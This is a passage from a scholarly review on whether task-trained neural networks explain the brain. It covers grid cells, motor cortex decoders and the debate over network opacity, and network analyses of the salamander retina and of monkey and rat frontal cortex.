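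On this point the critics seem to be right. The unified theory explains which targets produce grids, and both sides agree that whether grids appear depends on the target. Needing particular settings is not a fatal flaw because, as Dorrell and Whittington say, the brain might use those settings. The surround is a more serious problem, since recorded place cells do not have one. Sorscher and colleagues interpret it as inhibition that grid cells send to place cells with neighbouring preferred places, but there is no evidence yet for this link.

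Another defence is that these networks predict neural recordings. *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks* (Nayebi and colleagues, 2021), which predates the criticism, starts from the fact that most entorhinal neurons do not have neat grids. Its best networks explained nearly as much of the variance in one mouse's neurons as other mice's neurons did. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025), which Nayebi co-authored, still lists this among the closest matches between a model and a brain. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that these networks score well because their activity has more dimensions, which makes it easier to fit the recordings with weighted sums of that activity. Across the architectures they checked, networks with more dimensions did score higher.

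Sorscher and colleagues (2023) predicted the firing maps of 778 entorhinal neurons in rats. Their trained network did almost as well as neurons from another animal, and much better than perfect hexagonal grids. So did random maps that shared only the mean and covariance of the recorded ones, though these maps have no mechanism for tracking position. In vision, Cao and Yamins could cite the failure of controls as evidence that the prediction was difficult. Here a control succeeded, so a high score is poor evidence that the network and the rat track position in the same way.

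### What has to be added to the task

Since then, theorists have worked out which extra requirements do lead to grids. Dorrell and Whittington compare codes for position that differ in two respects. One is whether the code must support path integration, so that the current activity and the latest step determine the next activity. The other is how the model scores the code. Some scores keep rewarding a code for pushing apart positions that are already easy to distinguish, while others stop rewarding it once two positions are distinct enough. In every case the neurons cannot have negative activity, their overall activity is fixed, and there are too few of them to give each position its own cell. The best codes are then:

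| | Path integration not required | Path integration required |
|---|---|---|
| Score keeps rewarding separation | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Score stops once positions are distinct | Cells with several scattered fields | Several modules of grid cells |

Only the combination in the bottom right matches the brain. If neurons are plentiful, all four cases give place cells, which may help explain the 2022 results. Schaeffer and colleagues allowed errors of up to 10 cm. An arena 2.2 metres square contains only 484 squares of that width, and their networks could have 1,024 units or more, so a network of that size did not need to use its units efficiently.

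Some newer networks develop grid cells without place cells in their training targets. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues trained a network to integrate paths while keeping its codes for different places well separated and using little of its capacity, and it developed several grid modules. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) describes a recurrent network trained to predict an animal's next sensations from its movements and distorted versions of its earlier sensations. The network developed both grid cells and place cells, though place cells dominated under some settings. These results support explanation by task better than the earlier ones do, because nobody specified the shape of the cells' responses in the output.

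Even so, a network with the right lattices may not use them as the brain does. In the leading mechanistic model, activity forms a bump on a sheet of grid cells, and conjunctive cells push the bump along as the animal moves. Measured connections between grid cells and conjunctive cells fit this model well. When Sorscher and colleagues removed the most grid-like units from their network, it lost track of position, as the model implies. But later studies of similar networks found that cells firing in parallel bands did the path integration, and that the networks could track position without their grid cells. No task-trained network has yet reproduced the mechanism in which conjunctive cells push the bump.

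### How much the principle can still explain

The grid-cell case does not refute the contravariance principle. Cao and Yamins say the inference fails when a task leaves many solutions, and in the 2022 experiment, path integration in a small arena was such a task. Adding requirements narrowed the solutions towards the brain's, as the principle leads us to expect. In a footnote, Cao and Yamins had suggested limiting a network's size to constrain its solutions when the task is simple.

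This defence is too easy to make, because whenever a network trained on some task does not resemble the brain, a defender can say that the task wasn't hard enough. To be useful, the principle needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on how well the networks match the brain.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, propose one. They measure a task's difficulty at a given layer by the smallest number of units that the layer must put to real use for the network to do the task. Suppose two networks have the same kind of layered architecture, and a linear map (plus a constant) turns the activity of one into that of the other, exactly, at two successive layers. Yamins and Nayebi prove that individual units must then match as well, up to a change of scale. The share of matching units in the earlier layer is at least

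m / d

where m is the number of units the task requires and d is the number the layer has. If a task requires 60 units and the layer has 80, at least 75% must match. If the layer has 4,096, the theorem guarantees only about 1.5%. They also prove that for small enough networks on hard enough tasks, a linear match at the last layer spreads back to all the earlier ones.

They infer that convergence between networks and brains is "probably inevitable" when tasks are hard enough. The theorems don't establish this, because they assume that the two systems share a kind of architecture, and we don't know that brains are anywhere near the minimum size for their tasks. Feather and colleagues, including Nayebi, had been more cautious the year before, writing that even convergence on the best code "still critically depends on strong implementational constraints", and that biology's constraints are quite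 different from those of artificial networks.

A modeller who wants to explain a brain area by its task can therefore begin without brain data, by training many different networks on the task and checking whether they reach the same solution. If they don't, the task alone cannot explain what the brain does. The modeller then has to add constraints and find independent evidence that they apply to the brain. For grid cells, the constraint that firing rates cannot be negative is easy to justify. It is much harder to show that the entorhinal cortex has too few neurons for the territory it has to cover.

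Object recognition only partly passes this test. The networks share the few dimensions that best match the visual cortex, but equally accurate networks can differ in whether they are sensitive to the arrangement of an object's parts, and the task does little to explain that difference.

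## Motor cortex decoders and the objection that networks are opaque

A motor cortex decoder takes the activity of neurons in motor cortex, which helps to control movement, and estimates the movement an animal or person intends. A computer can then use this estimate to move a cursor or robotic arm. Researchers develop decoders mainly for people with paralysis. The first decoders were easy to understand, but the recurrent networks that outperform them are not. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, uses this history to argue that neuroscientists are losing understanding as they gain accuracy.

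### From a sum of arrows to a recurrent network

In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues published the population vector algorithm. It rests on the assumption that each neuron has a preferred direction of movement, and that its firing rate depends on the angle between this direction and the intended one:

rate = b + k cos(θ − θₚ)

Here θ is the intended direction, θₚ is the neuron's preferred direction, b is its baseline firing rate and k is the strength of the effect. To decode a movement, we draw an arrow for each neuron, with a length equal to the change in its firing rate from baseline. The arrow points in the neuron's preferred direction if the rate has risen and in the opposite direction if it has fallen. The sum of the arrows is the decoded movement.

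Suppose four neurons prefer up, right, down and left, k is 10, and a monkey intends to move 30° to the right of straight up. The rates change by 8.7, 5, −8.7 and −5, so the arrows add up to 17.3 upwards and 10 to the right, the correct direction. This works because the preferred directions are evenly spread. If a second neuron also prefers up, the upward total is 26 and the decoded direction is only 21° from vertical. Preferred directions in real motor cortex are uneven in this way, and the cosine is only an approximation of how the rates change. Even so, researchers used simple linear decoders of this kind for nearly three decades, partly because errors from uneven preferences matter less when the user can correct them while the decoder is running.

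Kalman filters, which Wu and colleagues brought into the field in 2006, also use linear relations between firing rates and movement, but they combine the velocity estimated from the neurons with a prediction based on the last velocity. If the prediction is 10 cm/s, the estimate from the neurons is 16 cm/s and the filter gives that estimate a quarter of the weight, the result is 11.5 cm/s. Combining the two makes the cursor less jittery.

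Sussillo, Stavisky and colleagues (2016), in *Making brain-machine interfaces robust to future neural variability*, compared a recurrent network with one of the best Kalman filters. They trained the network on recordings from one monkey on 154 days and from another on 250 days, spread over two to three years. On reaches left out of the training, the network explained 81% and 84% of the variance in the monkeys' hand velocity. The Kalman filter explained 57% and 52% even when refitted to each day's data, and 56% and 46% when fitted once to all the days.

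A linear decoder gains nothing from the extra days because it can't adjust when an electrode starts recording a different neuron. Suppose that for six months an electrode records a neuron that fires most for rightward movement, then shifts and records one that fires most for leftward movement. A linear decoder fitted to the whole year does best by ignoring that electrode. A recurrent network can use the activity on the other electrodes to work out which neuron the electrode is recording, and interpret its signal accordingly.

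When the monkeys used the decoders to move a cursor, they reached targets 7.3% and 10.8% faster with the network. The advantage was probably smaller here because a monkey that sees the cursor drift can correct it. When the researchers disabled the most informative electrodes, the advantage grew, and the monkeys hit 52% and 92% more targets per minute with the network.

### Why accuracy might cost understanding

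Chirimuuta takes her standard from de Regt, who holds that a theory is intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. The population vector meets this standard easily. If a neuron that prefers leftward movement fires more, the decoded movement shifts to the left. Nobody can say in advance how the same change will affect the recurrent network's output, because the effect depends on the other neurons and on what happened a moment before.

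She finds four features that make the older models easy to grasp. They are linear or nearly linear, so the effect of a change is at least roughly proportional to its size. The modellers state a hypothesis about what the neurons encode. Scientists can draw the models as diagrams of neurons or arrows. The modellers have also written down the function from inputs to outputs. In a trained network that function is spread over the weights, so the network lacks what the philosopher Kathleen Creel calls functional transparency.

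Chirimuuta thinks this problem will last, because a network predicts well by approximating a complicated, nonlinear function. Even if someone wrote that function out, it would have far more terms than the older models, and a neuroscientist could not tell by looking at it what difference a change in one variable would make. She expects the same trade-off wherever a system has many nonlinear dependencies and scientists want predictions outside tightly controlled experiments.

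But the older models are false, and it seems odd that a false model should give more understanding than an accurate one. Chirimuuta replies that understanding doesn't require true explanations. The brain is too complicated to understand as it is, so scientists have to leave some things out and distort others. Researchers went on using the population vector after experiments had contradicted its assumptions, and she takes this as a sign that a model can be true enough for a purpose. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, who designed images to control V4 neurons, proposed defining understanding as the ability to predict and control. Chirimuuta rejects this definition.

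In *The Brain Abstracted*, Chirimuuta (2024) treats simplification as central to neuroscience as a whole. According to a review of the book in BJPS Review of Books, she compares neuroscientists to people exploring an object by touch. They learn about the brain by manipulating it, usually in preparations cut off from normal behaviour and learning, so what they study is partly their own construction. A neuron's preferred direction fits this description fairly well, since researchers usually measure it while a monkey makes a few standard reaches in a laboratory.

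### Whether the trade-off is necessary

Networks usually beat linear decoders. In *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* (Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020), a recurrent network decoding cursor velocity from 164 motor cortex neurons explained 88% of the variance, compared with 78% for a linear filter. In *Real-time brain-machine interface in non-human primates achieves high-velocity prosthetic finger movements*, a shallow network more than doubled the peak speed of a monkey's virtual fingers compared with a Kalman filter. Researchers have since built transformer decoders, such as *SPINT* (2025).

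The clearest exception is MINT, a decoder from Perkins, Amematsro and colleagues (2025), in *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding*. MINT is based on a different hypothesis about motor cortex. The paper treats the firing rates of all the neurons at one moment as a point, and the activity during a movement as a path through such points. Under this hypothesis, the activity stays on a small set of paths, different tasks use different paths, and no neuron has a fixed relation to the direction of movement. For example, when a monkey turned a hand pedal, the paths for forward and backward cycling stayed far apart even when the hand's velocity was the same.

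MINT therefore stores a library of paths, each paired with its movement, and looks for the point on them that best accounts for the latest spikes. Suppose the library has one point from a slow reach and one from a fast reach. In the current interval, neuron A should fire 2 spikes and neuron B 5 at the slow point, while A should fire 5 and B 2 at the fast point. A actually fires 4 spikes and B fires 2. If spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, these counts are 2.5⁴ × 0.4² = 6.25 times as likely at the fast point as at the slow one. Between the two points, they are most likely eight-ninths of the way from slow to fast. If the hand moved at 10 cm/s at the slow point and 28 cm/s at the fast one, the decoded speed is therefore 26 cm/s.

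MINT beat the other interpretable decoders in every comparison, and it beat flexible machine-learning methods such as neural networks in 37 of 42 comparisons. The networks decoded velocity better when a monkey reached to random targets without repeating its movements. Without repeats to average, the researchers used a neural network to estimate the paths in MINT's library. The comparisons used recordings rather than live control of a cursor.

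MINT is still harder to understand than the population vector, as Chirimuuta could point out, because no one can say what one extra spike will do without consulting the library. But her more important claim is that scientists have to give up understanding to gain accuracy, and MINT gained accuracy through a better hypothesis. So the trade-off, though common, is not necessary. It may persist for predicting the spikes themselves. On one set of motor cortex recordings, a combination of transformers scored 0.386 bits per spike, and MINT scored 0.330. Perkins and colleagues suggest that some of the difference may come from fluctuations unrelated to behaviour.

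Tests of MINT also cast doubt on a step in Chirimuuta's argument. She thinks it reasonable to assume that models predict neural responses better because they represent the brain's computation more accurately. Perkins and colleagues simulated 1,200 spiking neurons whose output was a weighted sum of their spikes. A linear decoder, which has the same form as this mechanism, explained 98.2% of the variance when it used every neuron, and MINT explained 96.8%. With only 5% of the neurons, the linear decoder explained 77.3% and MINT 96.7%. Experimenters record only a small sample of the neurons in motor cortex, so the best decoder need not resemble the mechanism.

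Her view that a false model can provide understanding is more convincing, but whether it does depends on which parts are false. If neurons reliably signalled velocity, a decoder trained on forward cycling should work for backward cycling, which involves the same velocities. Every decoder that Perkins and colleagues tried failed this test. So the idea of fixed preferred directions seems to be wrong in a way that matters beyond simple reaches, and someone who relied on it would have misunderstood that aspect of motor cortex.

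### Understanding how a network was made

We might understand a network by understanding how it got its weights, even if nobody can follow the weights themselves. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network has millions of weights that no one can summarise, but the code specifies the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, and anyone who has taken a course in the subject can understand it.

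Lillicrap and Kording think there may be no short summary of how a trained network works. A player who follows three rules never loses at tic-tac-toe, although 255,168 games are possible. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go. Object recognition seems to be more like Go, because much of what people know about objects is arbitrary. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and one in a famous song is red. No short principle implies all this, so a system that knows it has to store it. Lillicrap and Kording therefore advise neuroscientists to study how the brain develops and learns, since the rules that govern these processes may be much simpler than the connections they produce.

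By this standard we understand the recurrent decoder quite well. Sussillo and colleagues trained it to reproduce hand velocity from months of recordings, and randomly altered the firing rates during training so that it would not depend too heavily on any one electrode. They showed that these alterations protected the decoder when electrodes failed. Adding more days of data did not, but it helped the decoder cope with the ordinary changes in the recordings over months.

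But this helps us understand the decoder, and we learn little about motor cortex, which did not develop by learning to report hand velocity. Lillicrap and Kording's approach is better suited to networks that learn to produce movements, as an animal does. Perkins and colleagues note that networks trained to generate muscle commands develop paths of activity like those in the cortex during cycling. Even then, the recipe may not be enough, since thousands of networks trained to track position never developed grid cells.

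Their argument also gives less reason to expect the decoder's weights to be hard to summarize. Reaching for a target involves few arbitrary facts like those in the balloon example, and MINT's success suggests that a fairly simple scheme can decode movement. Many of the arbitrary facts that the recurrent network had to learn were probably about the recordings, such as which neuron an electrode picked up in a given month. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) makes the related point that the recipe includes the training data and is therefore much less compact than the code.

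### Sullivan on the link between model and brain

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the debate about opacity is mostly misplaced. She notes that scientists often ignore how a model does its calculations. For example, a climate modeller whose program computes factorials doesn't need to know which of two methods it uses, because both give the same result. She thinks that link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent, limits understanding.

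Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated. The model is fully transparent, but its rules alone give only a how-possibly explanation, because nothing in the model shows that real families move for this reason. It explained very little until years later, when surveys and other studies of real neighbourhoods provided some evidence that families do.

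On her view, the strength of the link depends on the question we use the decoder to answer. If we ask whether motor cortex activity carries information about hand velocity, the link is strong, because the decoder predicts velocity on new trials in recordings from hundreds of days. We can learn this without knowing anything about the decoder's weights. If we ask how motor cortex moves the hand, there is almost no link. Glaser and colleagues warn that accurate decoding does not show that the brain makes the same transformations as the decoder, or even that the decoded area causes the movement. Somatosensory cortex, for example, might carry information about a movement because motor cortex sends it a copy of the command.

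This seems right about where the decoder falls short, but opacity makes the shortfall harder to fix. Researchers could look for evidence about Schelling's mechanism because they knew what it was. With an opaque decoder, they don't know which of its features to look for in the brain. Sullivan partly allows for this in a later paper, where she says that a model's inner details don't matter but the abstract features on which it bases its decisions do. Finding those features in a large recurrent network takes much of the work that critics of opacity have been asking for.

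Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions the comparison with Schelling and treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models. That description fits the decoder better, because its makers proposed no cause, whereas Schelling proposed one but lacked evidence for it. More evidence for the decoder would show that it accurately describes the relation between spikes and movement, but we would still lack an explanation.

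### Beisbart's conditions

Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025) tries to reconcile the optimists with the sceptics by setting out what it takes to understand why something happened. Beisbart requires a person to have an explanation, which is an argument that includes something like a law, a cause or a mechanism. The explanation may idealise a great deal, but it must be correct at least in its central respects. The person must also accept it with good reason and be able to draw conclusions from it, such as what would have happened if circumstances had been different.

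He first considers a scientist who trains a network, runs it once and gets a correct prediction. We can write what the network does as an argument: the inputs had certain values, the outputs depend on the inputs according to a function f, and so the outputs have certain values. The scientist can't tell whether f breaks down into laws or causes or only records correlations. A conventional weather simulation can be just as hard to follow, but its programmers know it contains an explanation because they put the laws of fluid motion into it. On this account, opacity matters when it hides whether a model contains an explanation.

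Researchers can sometimes extract a scientific law from a trained network. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the motions of the planets and extracted Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and built in Newton's second and third laws, which Beisbart describes as "explanation in, explanation out". By contrast, The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a transformer that learned to predict simulated orbits without learning the laws behind them.

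The optimists usually have another use of networks in mind, in which scientists run a trained model many times, changing one input at a time to see what difference it makes. For example, a climate model reproduced the observed warming only when its inputs included the effects of human activity. This method can reveal a cause without anyone looking inside the model, if the model captures the real dependencies and the inputs include every important cause.

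We cannot learn from a single run of the decoder why the monkey's hand moved left. We might learn a little more from many runs, by raising one neuron's firing rate in the input and seeing how the decoded movement changes. But Beisbart's proviso is a serious obstacle here, because the electrodes miss most of the neurons. If a recorded neuron fires together with an unrecorded one that drives the muscles, the decoder will rely on the recorded neuron, though that neuron may have no effect on the hand. The experiment would identify candidate neurons, which we could then test by stimulating or silencing them in the animal.

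Beisbart's account improves on Sullivan's in one respect. There can be excellent evidence that a model tracks the correlations in its target, which leaves little uncertainty about that link, even though nobody knows whether the model contains an explanation. The decoder is an example.

### Whether an explanation has to be understood

Craver and Kaplan think none of this affects whether a model explains. For them, a model that describes the mechanism correctly explains even if hardly anyone can understand it. The decoder still fails to explain because its units and connections do not represent neurons and synapses, as Chirimuuta agrees, and not because it is opaque. The researchers used the network only to approximate a function, so understanding every weight would not bring the decoder closer to meeting the 3M requirement.

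This is less clear-cut under Kaplan's lenient version of the requirement, which a partial match can satisfy. The decoder's inputs are the firing rates of real neurons, its output is the velocity of a real hand, and motor cortex helps move the hand. But a weight that links a neuron to the output may reflect only a correlation. To count the decoder as an explanation, we would need evidence that its dependencies match causes, and Sullivan and Beisbart ask for such evidence too.

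The population vector also does badly by the mechanist standard. It is easy to understand, but its assumptions about the neurons are false, and Chirimuuta herself says that neither it nor the networks describe the mechanism. She values it because it offers an answer to what the neurons compute and why. Thompson sides partly with the mechanists. She argues that the true explanation of something in the brain may be complicated, and that preferring models we can easily grasp could lead us away from it.

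Suppose a simulation of every neuron and connection between motor cortex and the arm muscles reproduces the monkey's reaches and correctly predicts the effect of silencing any cell, but no one can foresee what it will do without running it. Craver and Kaplan would say that it explains reaching, while de Regt would say that nobody yet understands reaching. Both could be right, since an explanation can be correct before anyone has learned to use it.

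In practice the two views are closer than this suggests. To find the details that mechanists count as relevant, researchers would have to test which of the simulation's cells and connections matter for, say, the direction of a reach. They would end up with a smaller model that people could follow if only a few mattered, or a correct explanation that was still hard to grasp if thousands did. The same tests on the recurrent decoder would show how a computer can read movement from a sample of spikes, but researchers would still have to study the animal to find out how the cortex produces it.

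## Networks taken apart to explain the retina, the frontal cortex and the fly visual system

Even when a trained network is too complicated to understand as a whole, a small part of it may account for most of its behavior in a particular situation. Researchers who find that part can describe how it works and then look for something similar in the brain. Research groups have done this with models of the salamander's retina, the monkey's frontal cortex and the fruit fly's visual system. Each group found a mechanism that can be explained in a few sentences, but the evidence that the animal uses it is much stronger in some cases than in others.

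### From a feature to a mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the inner workings of trained networks. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the field is running into problems neuroscientists have already met in studying the brain, and they set out the steps from an interesting finding to a mechanism.

If the activity of certain units reveals whether a picture contains a face, the network contains that information, but later layers may not use it. One way to check is to remove the information and see whether the network's answers change. In people, similarly, researchers can work out the category of a picture from activity in many visual areas, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the picture.

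If disturbing a network's units changes its responses, the units matter, but we still don't know what they do. Briefly silencing a song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing, yet a finch with permanent damage to the same region recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs regions downstream, so we learn little from it about what the region itself does. A researcher therefore has to propose an operation that the units perform, and predict what disturbing them should and shouldn't change.

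Before a mouse makes a planned movement, the activity of neurons on both sides of its frontal cortex predicts that movement. When Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover before it was time to move. The researchers needed both experiments to learn that either side can hold the plan and restore the other.

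Hu and colleagues add that a result may depend on how researchers measured it, and that a mechanism may be stable at one level of description but not another. For instance, a network can keep the same procedure throughout training while the parts that carry it out change. Even a well-established mechanism in a network is only a hypothesis about the brain, because the network may produce the same data in a different way.

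### The response to a missing flash

In the retina, bipolar and amacrine cells, often grouped together as interneurons, lie between the light receptors and the ganglion cells. In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) showed salamander retinas 50 minutes of photographs that changed every second and jittered to mimic small eye movements. They trained a three-layer network to reproduce the ganglion cells' firing. Each of its first two layers has eight types of unit, with copies of every type spread across the image. The network predicted responses to new photographs almost as accurately as the variability of the cells allowed.

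The researchers trained the network without any interneuron data, so they could then compare its units with 43 interneurons recorded from other retinas while a checkerboard flickered at random. They compared each cell with single units rather than a weighted sum of units, which is a stricter test than linear predictivity. The best-matching unit correlated with a cell about as well as the best-matching interneuron in their own recordings. Most of these interneurons were OFF cells, which respond to a drop in light, so the comparison provides less evidence about ON cells, which respond to a rise.

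The network also reproduced several responses that physiologists had discovered with artificial stimuli, though its training used only photographs. In one of them, a ganglion cell fires in time with regular flashes, then fires a larger burst when one is missing. At rates of 6 to 12 flashes a second, the burst comes later when the flashes are further apart, so the retina must keep some trace of the interval. Networks trained on random flicker did not show this response.

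Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, had already taken apart a network from the same project in three steps to find out how it does this.

1. They measured how much each first-layer unit contributes to the response. To do this, they raised the stimulus gradually from a blank screen to full strength, worked out at every stage how much a small change in the unit would change the output, averaged these sensitivities, and multiplied the average by the unit's activity. Suppose the output is a − b − 2, or zero if that is negative, and the full stimulus drives a to 6 and b to 1. The output is then 3. It stays at zero until the stimulus reaches 40% of full strength, so the average sensitivity is 0.6 for a and −0.6 for b. The contributions are 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 and 1 × −0.6 = −0.6, which add up to exactly 3.

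2. They combined units that behave alike. The first layer has 8 × 36 × 36 = 10,368 units. A flash fills the whole screen, so all the copies of one type respond identically, and their contributions add up to a single number. This leaves eight numbers to examine. For a moving bar, which looks the same all along its length, it leaves 288.

3. They kept only the types with large contributions and built a much smaller network from them.

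Three types were enough to account for the response to a missing flash. An OFF type produces the small responses to the regular flashes, and two ON types produce the burst. One ON type peaks early and has a long memory, so it adds up the effects of several flashes. A memory reaching back 240 milliseconds from the last flash, for example, would cover three flashes at 12 a second but only two at 6 a second. The other ON type peaks later and responds only to the last flash. The further apart the flashes are, the less the early type contributes and the more the late type delays the burst.

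This improved on the two existing explanations. One required bipolar cells to oscillate at the rhythm of the flashes, which recordings did not support. The other, with one ON and one OFF pathway, could shift the start of the burst but not its peak.

The small circuit in the 2023 analysis, however, was different. It had two OFF types and an ON type with a two-phase response, and one of the OFF types helped to drive the burst. Perhaps several circuits can produce the effect, and networks fitted to different data end up with different ones. Part of the difference may also come from labelling, since Tanaka and colleagues took account of a unit's effect on the ganglion cell when they called it ON or OFF. Earlier experiments with drugs had suggested that ON cells are needed, but both circuits require them, so a physiologist testing the mechanism would still have to decide which circuit to look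 for.

The explanation of another response also changed. Ganglion cells fire sooner after a large change in light than after a small one. In the 2019 reduction, a slow ON pathway cuts short the excitation from a fast OFF pathway. The ON pathway does this more strongly when the change is large, so the response peaks earlier. This matched an existing theory, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues point out that in the animal experiments behind that theory, the OFF pathway still showed the effect when drugs blocked the ON pathway. In their analysis, both pathways carry excitation and delayed inhibition, so either can show the effect alone.

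The analysis of moving bars also fits earlier models based on experiments. When a bar reverses direction, nearby ganglion cells fire a burst at a fixed delay, wherever the bar reverses. In the network, excitation lasts longer if the bar reverses further away, but inhibition is also stronger and cuts the excitation off. This agreement is good evidence that the method can find real mechanisms.

*A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* groups this work with studies that explain how the retina produces its responses, rather than what it encodes or why. For the missing flash, the work explains how the network produces its response. As of 2023, the circuit was still a how-possibly explanation of the retina. Researchers could test it by blocking one type of bipolar cell at a time and measuring when the burst comes, but they would first have to match units to cell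 types more firmly. Every signal in the network passes through the second layer, whereas some bipolar cells in the retina connect directly to ganglion cells. A single unit can also both excite and inhibit, whereas most retinal cells do only one or the other.

### How a network ignores colour

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues showed two monkeys a cloud of moving dots, some red and some green. A cue at the start indicated whether the monkey should report the main direction of movement or the main colour, which it did by looking at one of two targets. The same dots could therefore require opposite answers.

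Mante and colleagues recorded from 388 single neurons and 1,014 small groups of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in eye movements. Most neurons responded to a mixture of the choice, the motion, the colour and the cue. The researchers treated the activity of all the neurons at one moment as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. They found that the activity moved along one direction in this space as the choice formed, and that other directions reflected the strength of the motion and of the colour.

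The motion signal reached the monkey's prefrontal cortex even when motion was irrelevant, although many neuroscientists had assumed that the brain filters out the irrelevant feature earlier. Strong motion that the monkey was ignoring shifted the activity along the direction representing motion more than medium-strength motion that it was using. The directions representing the features also stayed nearly the same whichever feature mattered. Something therefore had to stop the motion signal from affecting the choice when the monkey was ignoring it.

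To find out what that could be, the researchers trained a recurrent network on the same kind of task. It received noisy motion and colour signals and a cue, and had to end each trial with an output of +1 or −1. Although they did not train it on the recordings, its activity moved in much the same way as the monkeys', so they examined how it worked.

With the motion and colour signals switched off, the network had a row of resting states, called a line attractor. Its state behaved like a ball in a long, level trough. The ball stays wherever it is along the bottom, so its position can record the evidence so far. If pushed up the side, it rolls back down, but not necessarily to where it started. The selection vector is the list of numbers that determines how far along the trough a push finally moves the ball.

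Suppose a pulse of motion pushes the ball 1 unit along the trough and 1 unit up the side. As the ball rolls back down, it moves another k units along the trough for every unit it descends, so it ends up 1 + k units from its starting point. The selection vector is (1, k). If the cue calls for motion, k is 1 and the ball ends up 2 units along the trough. If the cue calls for colour, k is −1 and the ball returns to where it started, so the pulse has no lasting effect. A colour pulse pushes the ball up in a different direction, for which k is 1 when the cue calls for colour and −1 when it calls for motion. The cue therefore changes how the network settles after a pulse, but not the pulse itself.

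This was a new idea about how the brain might select information, and it would probably have been hard to find by studying one neuron at a time. But the network did not fully match the monkeys. In the recordings, the motion and colour signals faded before the dots disappeared, while in the network they lasted. In one monkey, the colour signal looked so much like the choice signal that the researchers could not rule out early filtering. William Newsome, the senior member of the team, told a conference in April 2013 that nobody yet knew whether the brain works this way (Cognitive Neuroscience Society, 2013).

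### Other ways to solve the same task

Eleven years later, Mante and Sussillo helped to show that the recordings could not settle the question. Their 2024 paper with Pagan, Tang and colleagues, *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, starts from the fact that a pulse's lasting effect depends on both the push and the selection vector. The cue can change the selection vector, the part of the push along the trough, or the part of the push up the side. The paper proves that any network of this kind that performs the task must use one of these three mechanisms or a mixture of them, as long as the direction of the trough stays the same.

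The table uses the trough example to show one mechanism of each kind. Each pair of numbers gives the ball's movement along the trough when the pulse is relevant and when it is irrelevant.

| What the cue changes | Push along the trough, push up the side | k | Movement at first | Movement after settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the network settles | (1, 1) always | 1 or −1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| The push up the side | (1, 1) or (1, −1) | 1 always | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
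| The push along the trough | (1, 1) or (−1, 1) | 1 always | 1, −1 | 2, 0 |

All three give the right answer, but they differ in where the selection happens. A change in the push could come from sensory areas or the pathways leading out of them, while a change in settling has to happen in the decision-making area itself.

Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks from different random weights, and most came out close to the 2013 mechanism. The 2013 analysis could not have detected changes in the push in such networks, but a method that could detect them gave broadly the same result. Pagan and colleagues then designed networks that used other mixtures of changes in the push and changes in settling. These networks also performed the task, and their average activity resembled the recordings just as closely. The resemblance that Mante and colleagues found between their network and the monkeys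 was therefore not evidence that the monkeys relied on changes in settling rather than changes in the push.

To tell some of the mechanisms apart, the researchers trained rats on a version of the task that used sounds. Short pulses came from the left or the right and were high or low in pitch, and a cue told the rat which of the two features to count. Because each pulse came at a known, random time, they could measure how its effect on frontal activity developed. If the cue changes the push along the trough, the effects of relevant and irrelevant pulses should differ immediately. With the other two mechanisms, the difference should grow gradually.

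They found both patterns, and mixtures, among the seven rats they recorded. Sometimes one rat handled location and pitch differently. The theory also makes a prediction about behaviour. If the difference develops slowly, a pulse that arrives just before the decision has no time to be ignored or selected, so the cue should matter less for late pulses than for early ones. If it develops at once, timing should make no difference. The neural and behavioural measures were related as predicted, with a correlation of −0.73, although the researchers had calculated them from different pulses. (The sign is negative because a difference that grows after a pulse produces an effect that shrinks towards the end of the trial.)

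This is strong evidence that individual rats solve the task differently, even though all of them do it well. It doesn't identify each rat's mechanism, because the measure cannot distinguish a change in settling from a change in the push up the side. Silencing the recorded frontal area in three rats showed that they need it for the task, but by Hu and colleagues' argument, this doesn't show what the area does.

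The monkeys' mechanism is uncertain too. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted simple models directly to the monkeys' recordings. A model in which the cue changes how the activity settles fitted as well as one in which the cue subtly changes the inputs. The mechanism proposed in 2013 is therefore still a possible explanation, and perhaps the true one for some individuals.

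The case also weakens arguments from tasks to brains that treat agreement between trained networks as evidence that a task has only one good solution. Unlike the grid-cell networks, which reached different solutions to one task, the thousand networks here mostly reached the same solution, while the animals differed from one another. The training method seems to have favoured one of several solutions that work. Anyone who relies on convergence between networks has to check whether other solutions exist, and finding them in this case took algebra rather than more training.

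### A network with the fly's wiring

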